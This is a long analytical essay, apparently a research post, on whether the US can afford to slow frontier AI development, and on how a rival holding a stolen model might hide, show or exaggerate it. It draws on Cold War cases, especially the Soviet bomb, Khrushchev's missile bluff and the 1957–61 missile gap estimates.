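In late 2026 several American technology leaders called for "pacing", which means deliberately developing frontier AI below the maximum speed. In a forum post of December 1, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that whether America can risk this should be judged by what the gap between American and Chinese models would become if American companies slowed down, rather than by the present gap.

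They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part comes from smuggled compute, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, researchers returning from America, and the help Chinese developers get from American models. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence may be large and it is comparatively easy to fix.

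How much of B's progress depends on A affects how soon B catches up if A slows down. Suppose A halves its pace while B is two months behind and moving at 0.7 of A's old pace. If all of B's progress comes from its own work, B catches up after ten months. If only 0.4 comes from its own work and the other 0.3 from following A, the 0.3 also halves, and B's total pace drops to 0.55. After a year, B is still behind by 1.4 months of progress at A's old pace. A rival that relies entirely on stealing finished models stays behind no matter how slowly A goes.

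The essay *America First* points out a tension between two common claims, that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. To the extent that the second claim is true, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too.

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI mostly don't show whether China's progress is home-grown or depends on American inputs. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, which measures the current gap and could fit either case. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That forecast depends on how much of China's recent progress would continue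 without American inputs.

Some American inputs would go on helping China after the supply stopped. Smuggled chips keep working, and researchers who return to China keep what they learned, so both can raise China's growth rate for years. Stolen weights and distilled answers go out of date faster, though they may still have some lasting benefit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at the AI company Zyphra, says that developers now use distilled data mostly to give a model a start, and that larger gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developer does that training on its own chips. The essay also suggests that Chinese companies could pay domestic experts for much of the data they now distill, and that they choose distillation mainly because it is far cheaper.

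## How the thief decides to conceal, show or exaggerate what it has

Country A can forecast from B's jump only because B put its new system where A could test it. B could have kept the stolen model private, and A would then not have seen the jump.

A government might show a stolen model to deter an enemy or to win concessions in talks over export controls. A company might show one to win customers, investors and prestige. But outsiders who test the model may discover where it came from. The victim would then look for the spy or the weak server that let the thief in, and the thief would lose its access to later models.

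A simple rule describes the trade. Let *V* be the value to the thief of showing the capability, *q* the chance that showing it reveals the theft, and *L* the value of continued secrecy, which the thief loses if the victim finds out. The thief should show what it has if

*V* > *qL*

With *V* = 4 and *L* = 10, showing is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.4. At a *q* of 0.3, the thief gains 4 and expects to lose 3. At 0.5, it expects to lose 5.

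Much of *L* is the value of future thefts, so it depends on whether the thief can expect to steal again. A thief that expects a new model from its spy every six months has a lot to protect. If the spy has just retired, *L* might fall to 3, and showing the model would be worthwhile even if exposure were certain. Other things equal, the thieves most willing to show a stolen model are those that can't easily steal another, so their jumps are the least likely to repeat.

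The rule ignores that A may respond to the jump itself, by building more data centers or tightening export controls, whether or not it suspects a theft. If that response would lower B's payoff by 2, the gain from showing falls to 2, and B should show only if *q* is below 0.2.

### Capabilities that depend on secrecy

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls the exceptions clandestine capabilities. For example, a way of breaking into an enemy's missile controls may become useless once the enemy learns about the flaw and fixes it. A state can't deter anyone with such a capability while keeping it secret, but may lose the capability by proving that it exists.

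Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes gain by showing clandestine military capabilities, which many scholars had assumed states always hide. In an International Security podcast interview, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that the choice depends on whether the state has another way to do the same thing and how easily the rival could counter the capability. States should hide a unique capability that a rival could counter quickly, and can show one that has substitutes and would take a rival years to counter. Mixed cases are harder to predict.

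The choice also depends on the political situation. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, showing a capability may make the rival back down, but unless the state can make its gains permanent, the rival can fix the weakness it exposed and return to the dispute two years later. Long thinks showing a capability is most useful in peacetime, when it can shape a rival's plans for years.

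American submarine hunting fits the theory well. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this capability secret because it had no other equally good source of warning of a major war and feared that the Soviet Union could easily respond. By the 1980s American officials were discussing submarine hunting openly in Congress, because they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew they needed them.

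Between those periods, a spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy gave the secret to Moscow. The Soviet Union acted on it without announcing anything. According to Long, it built longer-range missiles and moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them, and the United States took a while to work out what had happened. The move was visible but also had innocent explanations. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, attributes the move to better missiles, improving Western submarine hunting and an old Soviet preference for defense, without mentioning spies. A thief can use what it stole fairly openly if it might plausibly have done the same thing anyway.

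Green and Long's theory, which was not written about stolen AI models, fits a thief's access better than the stolen model itself. A victim can end that access by firing a spy or repairing a server. If the thief has no other way in, its access is both unique and easy to counter, which favors secrecy. But the victim can't take back a copied file, and the stolen model will keep working after everyone knows about the theft. A thief that cares only about this one model therefore has much less reason to hide it than a state with a secret way of tracking submarines.

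The thief can also take a middle course and show what a capability does but hide how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real while allegedly feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Holmes, a naval strategist, makes a similar point about weapons in general and adds that under complete secrecy, crews may use a weapon badly because they can't practice realistically with it.

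### Why a strong side may act weak

Green and Long mainly consider a rival that fixes its own weakness. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) considers one that prepares for a fight. A strong state usually wants its opponent to know it is strong, because the opponent will then concede more. But if talks fail and war follows, the strong state would rather face an unprepared opponent.

Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, which involved no theft. China wanted to keep American forces away from its border, yet it hid the army that might have deterred them. In late November the American command believed at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea, but there were more than 300,000, and they defeated the American-led offensive.

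In Slantchev's model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. The opponent doesn't know, and either accepts the demand or fights. If it fights, it can first pay for extra arms, which are worth the price against a strong enemy but not against a weak one. It therefore arms only if it thinks the chance that its enemy is strong is at least

*t* = (*k* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

Here *k* is the cost of arming as a share of the value in dispute, and *s* and *w* are how much arming reduces a strong and a weak enemy's chance of winning. If arming costs 15 percent of that value and cuts a strong enemy's chance by 30 percentage points but a weak one's by only 5, then *t* is 10/25, or 40 percent.

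A strong side can exploit this by sometimes making the modest demand that a weak side would make. It can't do so every time. If the opponent starts out thinking strength 50 percent likely, and strong and weak sides always make the same demand, it learns nothing from the demand and arms. So the strong side acts weak just often enough to leave the opponent at its 40 percent threshold after a modest demand. If *p* is the opponent's starting belief, that frequency is

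*f* = *t*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *t*))

which is two thirds in this example. If arming cost only 10 percent of the value in dispute, *t* would fall to 20 percent and the strong side would act weak only a quarter of the time.

Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer when arming would do more to reduce a strong enemy's chances. This is surprising, because the strong side then gains most from catching its opponent unprepared. But an opponent in so much danger will arm on a slight suspicion, so it is harder to lull. Slantchev therefore predicts concealment when a display would make the opponent prepare and preparing is costly enough that the opponent will put it off unless it sees a clear threat.

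Slantchev thinks the same logic applies wherever making a threat can provoke a response that weakens the threat. That would include a rival with a stolen AI model. If A is already building data centers as fast as it can, B gains little by looking weak, because A will not relax. If A is deciding whether to slow down, B has much more reason to hide its new model, since a visible jump in B's abilities might persuade A to keep going.

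### The Soviet bomb and the TASS statement

Espionage had saved the Soviet atomic program a year or two by the time of its first test, on August 29, 1949, according to Burr (2009). Moscow said nothing about the test. Burr, drawing on the work of the historian David Holloway, attributes this silence to Soviet leaders not wanting to give the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear weapons work. That motive is closer to the one Slantchev describes than to the one Green and Long describe. An atomic bomb still works when others know about it, so Moscow's clandestine capability, in Green and Long's sense, was its spies rather than the bomb, and it continued to hide them.

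A thief that tries to conceal a capability can wrongly believe it has succeeded. The Soviet Union's secrecy failed within days. On September 3 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. American scientists worked out from such debris that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb, and they dated the explosion to within a few days. Burr thinks Stalin and his colleagues were probably stunned when the United States announced this, because they didn't know the Americans had a detection system.

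*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949) announced on September 23 that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." and did not mention a bomb. Two days later the Soviet news agency TASS replied with a statement, quoted at length in New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*, that neither confirmed nor denied a test. TASS said that Soviet builders of canals, mines and power stations did much large-scale blasting, which might have attracted attention abroad. It then claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947.

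The English text of the TASS statement said that in 1947 the country already "had this weapon at its disposal", but the Russian text could be read as saying only that it had the weapon now. TASS also said that the news gave no grounds for alarm and that Moscow still wanted to ban atomic weapons, according to *Russia and the Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper report. The report also says that a Soviet official in Germany said the atomic experiments had reached a decisive stage by January 1949, which is hard to reconcile with a finished bomb in 1947.

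Few people abroad believed the Soviet claim to have had the bomb since 1947. Well-informed sources in Washington told reporters that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have a bomb it hadn't tested, and that American instruments would have detected an earlier test. In a CIA survey of foreign broadcasts, the few commentators who discussed the date rejected it. But the claim didn't expose the spies. Broadcasters explaining how the Soviet Union had built the bomb repeatedly gave most of the credit to German scientists.

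Under the rule, Truman's announcement left Moscow with less to lose by talking, because silence could no longer prevent an American response. Moscow could still gain something if others thought its bomb was two years old and its stockpile correspondingly larger, so in less than a month it went from hiding the bomb to exaggerating its age. It had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951. The American response it had feared still came. In April 1950, NSC 68, an American policy paper prompted partly by the test, called for a massive increase in military spending.

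### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated on a much larger scale, and without any theft. In November 1957, as Time's *Russia Shooting Match* reported, he told an American correspondent that nobody could stop Soviet ballistic missiles and proposed a "peaceful rocket contest" to anyone who doubted them. The US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959) traced a change in Soviet claims from "serial" to "volume" production of intercontinental missiles, and noted how little detail the Soviet Union made public. In January 1960, according to a CIA study (1960), Khrushchev declared that his country could wipe any attacker "off the face of the earth".

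Nikita Khrushchev also said that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages. In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, his son Sergei recalls asking how he could say that when the country had no more than half a dozen intercontinental missiles. His father laughed and said that he wasn't planning a war, so the number didn't matter as long as Americans thought he had enough to strike back.

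The son wrote this some four decades later and plainly admired his father, so the exact words may be unreliable. But he had worked on Soviet missiles himself, and the basic charge is much older than his memoir. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) described a Soviet attempt to deceive the West about strategic weapons for political gain.

The bluff made secrecy more important. In 1955 Khrushchev had rejected an American plan for each side to fly over the other's territory, because the flights would have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was. In 1961 he didn't take up Kennedy's idea of a joint flight to the moon, partly for the same reason. By 1963 the Soviet Union had several dozen of a newer missile, enough to deter an attack. Khrushchev no longer needed secrecy to hide how few missiles he had, and he now thought it would help if the Americans knew about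 the newer ones.

The rule also applies to a bluff if *q* is the chance that others discover how little the bluffer has, and *L* is the harm that discovery would do. Khrushchev's *L* was large, because he feared that the Americans might attack if they learned the truth. His claims also helped the American military get money for more missiles, even though the Soviet lead did not exist.

Slantchev's model gives a reason to distrust claims like these. Boasting takes almost no resources, so a weak state can do it as easily as a strong one. Khrushchev was more believable because the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, but he made up the number of missiles it had. A country with one stolen AI model could exaggerate its research program in a similar way, since outsiders could confirm that the model was real but would have to guess at the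 program behind it.

### Four ways to use a stolen model

Nobody appears to have studied how the holder of a stolen frontier model would make this choice, so we can only reason about the options from the theories and the Soviet cases.

B might use the model privately, for intelligence work, hacking or AI research. A would then underrate what B has now, the opposite of its mistake after a visible jump, though it would still be roughly right about B's talent and compute. A might notice B's engineers working unusually fast or its hackers improving, but these signs have many possible causes. The absence of a jump also wouldn't be good evidence that nobody had robbed A, since under Green and Long's conditions a thief with one fragile source has strong reason to stay quiet.

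If B sells access to the model instead, A can measure its quality and get some idea of how many users B has the chips to serve, so A is less likely to overestimate how many copies B can run. A would still learn little about whether B could train another model. Any customer could find evidence of the theft, so the chance of exposure grows with time. If the chance were 5 percent each month, the total would reach 46 percent after a year, and with *L* at 10, a year of sales would have to be worth more than 4.6 to justify the risk.

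B could lower the risk by selling a weaker version. Suppose it sells a system six months behind A's best and keeps another that is only two months behind for itself. A then sees B gain six months instead of ten, which is easier to attribute to good ordinary work. Like Slantchev's strong state making a modest demand, B gives up some of the immediate benefit so that A will not prepare.

Publishing the weights would probably win B the most prestige, and many developers would build on its model. But A could then compare the file with its own, which is a much better test for theft than comparing answers, and B could never withdraw the copies. A repeat thief should therefore rarely publish an unaltered stolen model. It might instead train a new model on the stolen one's answers and publish that. Because B would be running the stolen copy on its own chips, A would have no record of the questions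 B asked it. Observers would see a model that B really had trained, and would give B's researchers too much credit for its quality.

B could also write a research paper that credits the gain to its own methods. The paper could accompany a paid service or published weights, and like the TASS statement it would attach a false history to a real capability. It would mislead A about B's talent more than a release alone, because it would give A an explanation for the gain. Under the rule, with *L* at 10, a paper worth 1 to B is worth adding only if it raises the chance of exposure by less than 10 percentage points. It might lower that chance if it stops people from looking further.

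A vague paper is easy to write, so it should persuade nobody. A paper detailed enough for other laboratories to reproduce the gain is better evidence that B made the progress itself, because a thief with only the weights would find such a paper hard to fake. But if B also stole A's methods, it could publish those. Other laboratories would confirm that the methods worked, and perhaps only A's own researchers would recognize them.

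## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. This "missile gap" didn't exist, and theft had nothing to do with the mistake. Soviet engineers had learned from captured German missiles and from some 400 German specialists whom Moscow took east after the Second World War, but Western intelligence knew about this and interviewed the specialists who came home.

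The mistake followed a real jump in Soviet capability in 1957. In *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), American agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had probably tested two ICBMs, on August 21 and September 7. On October 4 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December the agencies had moved their estimated date for the first usable Soviet ICBMs from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They had good evidence about the tests but almost none about how many missiles Soviet factories were building or where the army might be installing them.

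### Six estimates in four years

The first estimate after Sputnik, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957), was the most alarming. The agencies judged that Moscow gave ICBMs extremely high priority and might already have a crash program. They expected up to ten prototypes by mid-1959, and thought the Soviet Union could probably have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten and 500 within two or three years.

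In August 1958 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have its first ten ICBMs in 1959, 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. They had changed the date for the first ten but otherwise kept much the same timetable. The State Department's Office of the Historian published the estimate, NIE 11-5-58, as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*.

By February 1960, when the agencies approved NIE 11-8-59, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, Soviet testing had gone more slowly than they had expected, and they no longer believed in a crash program. They made missiles on launchers their main measure, since nobody can fire an ICBM without a launcher. They forecast 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later.

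Six months later the agencies couldn't agree on a forecast. NIE 11-8-60, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, described three possible Soviet programs and recorded which one each agency found most likely. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, chose a program that would reach 400 launchers by mid-1963. Air Force intelligence chose one that would reach 700, and Army and Navy intelligence chose one that would reach 200. Their figures for mid-1961 appear in a May 1961 memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

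The agencies lowered their main estimate in June 1961, then lowered it much further on September 21 in NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| Estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy | Main figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500, as capacity | Same | Same | None |
| August 1958 | 100 to 500, as capacity | Same | Same | None |
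| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 | 400 (CIA) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No separate figure | 75–125 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | | | 91 |

The actual numbers of Soviet missiles come from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 but only four or five times too high for mid-1963. Even the Army and Navy's figure of 50, which most of their colleagues thought absurdly low, was about twelve times too high.

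The analysts were right that a Soviet buildup was coming, but they expected it too early and with the wrong missile. The SS-6, which flew in 1957 and also launched Sputnik, was a good rocket but a poor weapon because it was huge, could not hold its fuel for long, and needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment. The Soviet Union installed it at only one operational location and waited for a smaller missile, the SS-7. In 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had probably made this decision in about 1958. Until they reached that conclusion, every successful SS-6 test had looked to them like progress toward a large SS-6 force.

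### Capacity mistaken for a plan

The figure of 500 missiles in the early estimates was a measure of what the Soviet Union could build. In footnotes to the 1958 estimate, the analysts explained that they had picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and that neither number was an estimate of how many missiles the Soviets needed or would have. In 1957 they had also arbitrarily defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles.

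This distinction was hard to preserve outside the agencies. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written to his father's staff secretary, summarized the 1958 estimate as meaning that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, and perhaps in 1961. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, testified that they "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. His listeners had little reason to care about the word "could", because people planning a country's defenses usually want to know what it may face.

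The number 500 may also predate the missile. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces it to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying over Moscow, and Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many. The analysts estimated production from the floor space of the Moscow factory, two shifts of workers and a steady rise in efficiency, then added output from a second factory they expected the Soviets to build. They forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, roughly the number they thought the Soviets would need to attack the United States.

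CIA economists noticed that the last digits of the Soviet Bison bombers' tail numbers ran only from 0 to 4. The factory was making planes in batches of five, not ten, so output was about half the estimate. According to Kaplan, the dispute ended only when Sputnik allowed the Air Force to replace its forecast of 500 bombers with one of 500 missiles and keep its view of Soviet aims. The estimates confirm that the missile figure was arbitrary, but not that it came from the bomber figure. Still, the agencies had just abandoned a large bomber forecast when they made an equally large missile forecast with even less evidence.

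In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in an unpublished note that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". The note survives in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too important to leave them out. In June the CIA (1961) pointed out that analysts could project future numbers of many Soviet weapons from a fairly firm count of current stocks, but had no such count for ICBMs.

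### American practice as the model

The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the bomber and missile errors to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and behaves as one's own side would. The United States relied on long-range bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to want them too, though it had little experience of long-range bombing. In 1955 they forecast that it would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but by mid-1960 they estimated that it had 135.

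The analysts calculated how many ICBMs the Soviets would need to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force. American planners might well have sized a force this way. But Soviet leaders put most of their early effort into missiles that could reach Europe, and by September 1961 they had an estimated 250 to 300 medium-range launchers. The agencies then admitted that Soviet planners seemed to want more of these missiles than the agencies had supposed.

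In August 1960, US intelligence analysts wrote that the results of their calculations varied too much with the assumptions to show how many ICBMs the Soviets wanted. They still needed a forecast, so they combined these calculations with general ideas about Soviet strategy and production. They also used American experience for technical details. In the 1960 edition of *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they acknowledged "considerable reliance" on the general state of the art and "US analogy" when estimating the Soviet missile's accuracy.

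American experience could also point toward the right answer. In the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the CIA must have missed most of the tests. Convair's engineers needed at least twenty tests before they could call a missile ready, so six did not fit a forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960. An Air Force colonel investigated for Dulles and found no missing tests. Over the following months, Dulles's staff accepted that the count was right and the forecast was wrong.

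Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, made similar use of what contractors said about American missile bases. He worked out that a Soviet force of 500 ICBMs would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which someone should have noticed if they existed.

### Room for missiles in unphotographed territory

By April 1960 an interagency working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have ICBM launchers. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It judged none of the others probable and four possible, could not decide about twelve, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

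But American planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Howard Stoertz, who wrote a talking paper on the missile gap for the CIA in 1968, recalled that the estimators had refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that no missiles had been deployed. Their caution was reasonable up to a point, but Army intelligence objected in 1960 that the agencies already had important negative evidence and that dismissing it led to unrealistic overestimates.

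A calculation supports the Army. Suppose American planes had photographed only a tenth of the territory suitable for ICBMs, and analysts would have recognized any site in the pictures. A force of 160 launchers, at eight per site, would have needed 20 sites. If the Soviets had scattered these at random, the chance that all 20 lay outside the photographed tenth would have been 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If there had been only one site, the chance would have been 90 percent. So finding nothing was more than seven times as likely with one site as with 20. An analyst who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should have lowered the probability of 20 sites from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

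The real evidence was weaker than this. The Soviets might have avoided building under American flight paths, and analysts did not recognize every site. Construction of an SS-6 complex at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, began in the 1950s, but analysts did not firmly identify it until 1962. Even so, the Soviets could have hidden a few launchers in the unphotographed areas much more easily than 150.

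Some officers at SAC did not accept this limit. According to Fred Kaplan, they gave briefings claiming that the Soviets had hidden ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If the Soviets could hide missiles anywhere, photographs that showed none could not prove the officers wrong.

### Services with budgets to defend

Each service's estimate of the Soviet missile force generally suited its budget interests. A large Soviet force was a reason to buy more American bombers and missiles, most of which would go to the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their estimates were the lowest. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and thought the footnotes supported the services' short-term interests.

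The lower estimates were closer to the truth, but other agencies distrusted them because of who had made them. The Navy's credibility also suffered because its intelligence chief, Keith Brewer, who had worked on the American bomb project, had refused for many years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. His skepticism about Soviet ICBMs in 1961, however, was nearly right.

The disagreement also didn't reach some of the people who most needed to know about it. Analysts at RAND, which worked mainly for the Air Force, received only Air Force figures. They tested their arguments about American vulnerability with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500 and thought this was generous, unaware that other agencies were forecasting as few as 50.

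Budgets do not explain the CIA's error, because the agency had no missiles to buy. Its staff had also exposed the bomber mistake, yet Dulles backed a figure of 150 when the Soviet Union had 4 launchers. Part of the reason seems to be that nearly everyone in the dispute, including the CIA's skeptics, believed Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) counts the missile gap among mistaken "sprints" for new military technology and warns of cognitive and cultural biases that make people see threats that aren't there. Self-interest may explain why the Air Force figure was the highest, but shared expectations better explain why all the agencies erred in the same direction.

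British analysts had very similar raw intelligence to the Americans, and perhaps the same, but they made different assumptions about the Soviet ICBM program and estimated it more accurately. This suggests that the Americans could have avoided their error even with poor data. But the British probably had no generally better method, because for most of the period they were fairly bad at estimating Soviet medium-range missiles. Both intelligence services were also somewhat slow to change their views.

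### How the numbers came down

The U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, photographed the Tyuratam test range in August 1957. Its pictures were sharp but covered little of the country. President Eisenhower stopped the flights over Soviet territory for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because Moscow complained about them. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk and another suspected ICBM site, Yur'ya, and the flights ended for good.

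Corona, the first American spy satellite, replaced the U-2. In August 1960 its first fully successful mission returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The resolution was lower, but the satellite could cover enough ground that finding no missiles was convincing evidence of their absence. A mission that December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and analysts identified two ICBM complexes in pictures taken in June and July 1961.

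In October 1960 Moscow announced that the head of its missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had died in an air crash. An unusual number of planes flew to the Tyuratam test range, and testing stopped for three months. From these signs and later reports, analysts worked out that a new missile had exploded on the launch pad. It was the SS-7, so the Soviet Union was not relying on the SS-6 alone.

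In the spring of 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that the Soviet lead was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. Penkovsky could have been wrong or lying, but his report agreed with the evidence from the test range and, by late summer, with the satellite pictures. In September a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads. By then the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

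The final correction was sudden because the agencies got better pictures, but they had reasons to doubt their forecasts well before then. The low number of Soviet tests had first puzzled the CIA more than three years before the correction. By the summer of 1959, the agencies had detected 25 Soviet tests, while their outside experts had expected 30 to 40. The experts concluded that the Soviet program was proceeding deliberately, but still thought it could produce 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

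One explanation for the delay, according to Stoertz, is that the estimators meant to adjust their early dates gradually. Each new estimate began with the last one, so an unsupported number could survive for years. A March 1957 review, *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54*, had already warned that agreement between an old estimate and a new one did not prove the old one right. The reviewers nevertheless judged the old estimate basically sound.

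Lowering the estimates was also politically risky. In January 1960 the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick". The new method was an improvement, but to suspicious senators it looked like a way to hide the danger. Even after September 1961, Air Force intelligence thought that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963.

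### How much the gap drove the American buildup

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in protected silos and 41 submarines that could each carry 16 Polaris missiles. The missile gap is an obvious explanation for so large a force, and some evidence supports it. Bird and Bird report that after Sputnik the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. The Air Force won approval for Minuteman in early 1958. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, asked Congress in March 1961 to speed up Polaris and expand Minuteman production capacity.

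The timing of other decisions fits less well. The Navy began Polaris in 1956, before the first Soviet ICBM test. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, weeks before the administration asked for more missiles. In July Kennedy requested another $3.2 billion for defense in response to the Berlin crisis, much of it for non-nuclear forces.

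The September estimate also arrived before the government had settled its long-term plans. According to the Office of the Historian's document list *September 1961*, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, had submitted recommendations on nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967 only three days earlier. If the government had wanted only to match the Soviet Union, a forecast of 75 to 125 Soviet launchers in mid-1963 would have justified far fewer than 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

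Gresham says in a popular history that McNamara wanted to match the Soviet force and had to rely on SAC's inflated estimates. But Gresham confuses American missiles with Soviet ones in the same passage, so it is weak evidence. The passage also suggests another motive. SAC seems to have been pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times what the country eventually built, so 1,000 could look like restraint.

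One serious argument for Polaris and Minuteman did not depend on which side had more missiles. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued that Soviet missiles might destroy SAC's bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. Putting missiles in submarines and underground silos was a sensible response. Wohlstetter said comparing the two arsenals was beside the point, but the danger seemed urgent partly because estimates of Soviet missiles were high. If the Army and Navy were right, the Soviets would not have had enough missiles for such an attack before mid-1963, when the United States would already have several Polaris submarines at sea.

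The missile gap scare probably did more to hurry the American buildup than to determine its final size. The government had begun some of these weapons before the scare and kept building them after it ended. President Eisenhower's response also shows that a high estimate did not have to cause panic. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had relied on assumptions such as a second factory, which the Soviets never built, and Eisenhower felt able to resist the new alarm. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* credits him and his last two defense secretaries with a more sophisticated understanding of nuclear deterrence than many of their critics had.

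### The Soviet response

American analysts had foreseen how a buildup might affect Moscow. They wrote in the February 1960 estimate that new protected American missile sites would cause "a steep increase" in the number of ICBMs the Soviets needed, because protected missiles are harder to destroy. This is a direct example of the security dilemma.

The Soviet Union did build many more, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. The agencies that had earlier forecast a large Soviet force that did not exist then underestimated how large the real one would become. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that American forecasters in the 1960s did not foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Critics later used such errors to argue that the CIA habitually underestimated Moscow.

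It is harder to say how much of the Soviet buildup was a reaction to the American one. Khrushchev's decision to put medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 is often explained partly as a quick way to offset the American lead, which the Kennedy administration had made public the previous autumn. The Soviet retreat from Cuba gave Moscow another reason to want a larger force at home. But Soviet leaders had their own plans for a buildup well before then. In 1961 Penkovsky told his handlers that the great missile force was a hoax, but he also warned that the whole Soviet economy was working to make it real.

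## When a sudden jump is read as hostile intent

Estimates of Soviet missiles also shaped what Americans thought the missiles were for. A country that wanted only to deter an attack would hardly need 500 ICBMs by 1961, so anyone who believed that estimate had a reason to think Moscow meant to strike first. Country A could likewise infer country B's intentions from its strength after watching it close ten months of a 12-month gap in one quarter.

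### From speed to purpose

A's argument might go like this:

1. B has sped up.
2. Speeding up is costly, so B must have taken money, chips and researchers away from other uses.
3. A state that wanted only to be safe would not have paid so much.
4. So B wants an advantage over A, and probably means to use it.

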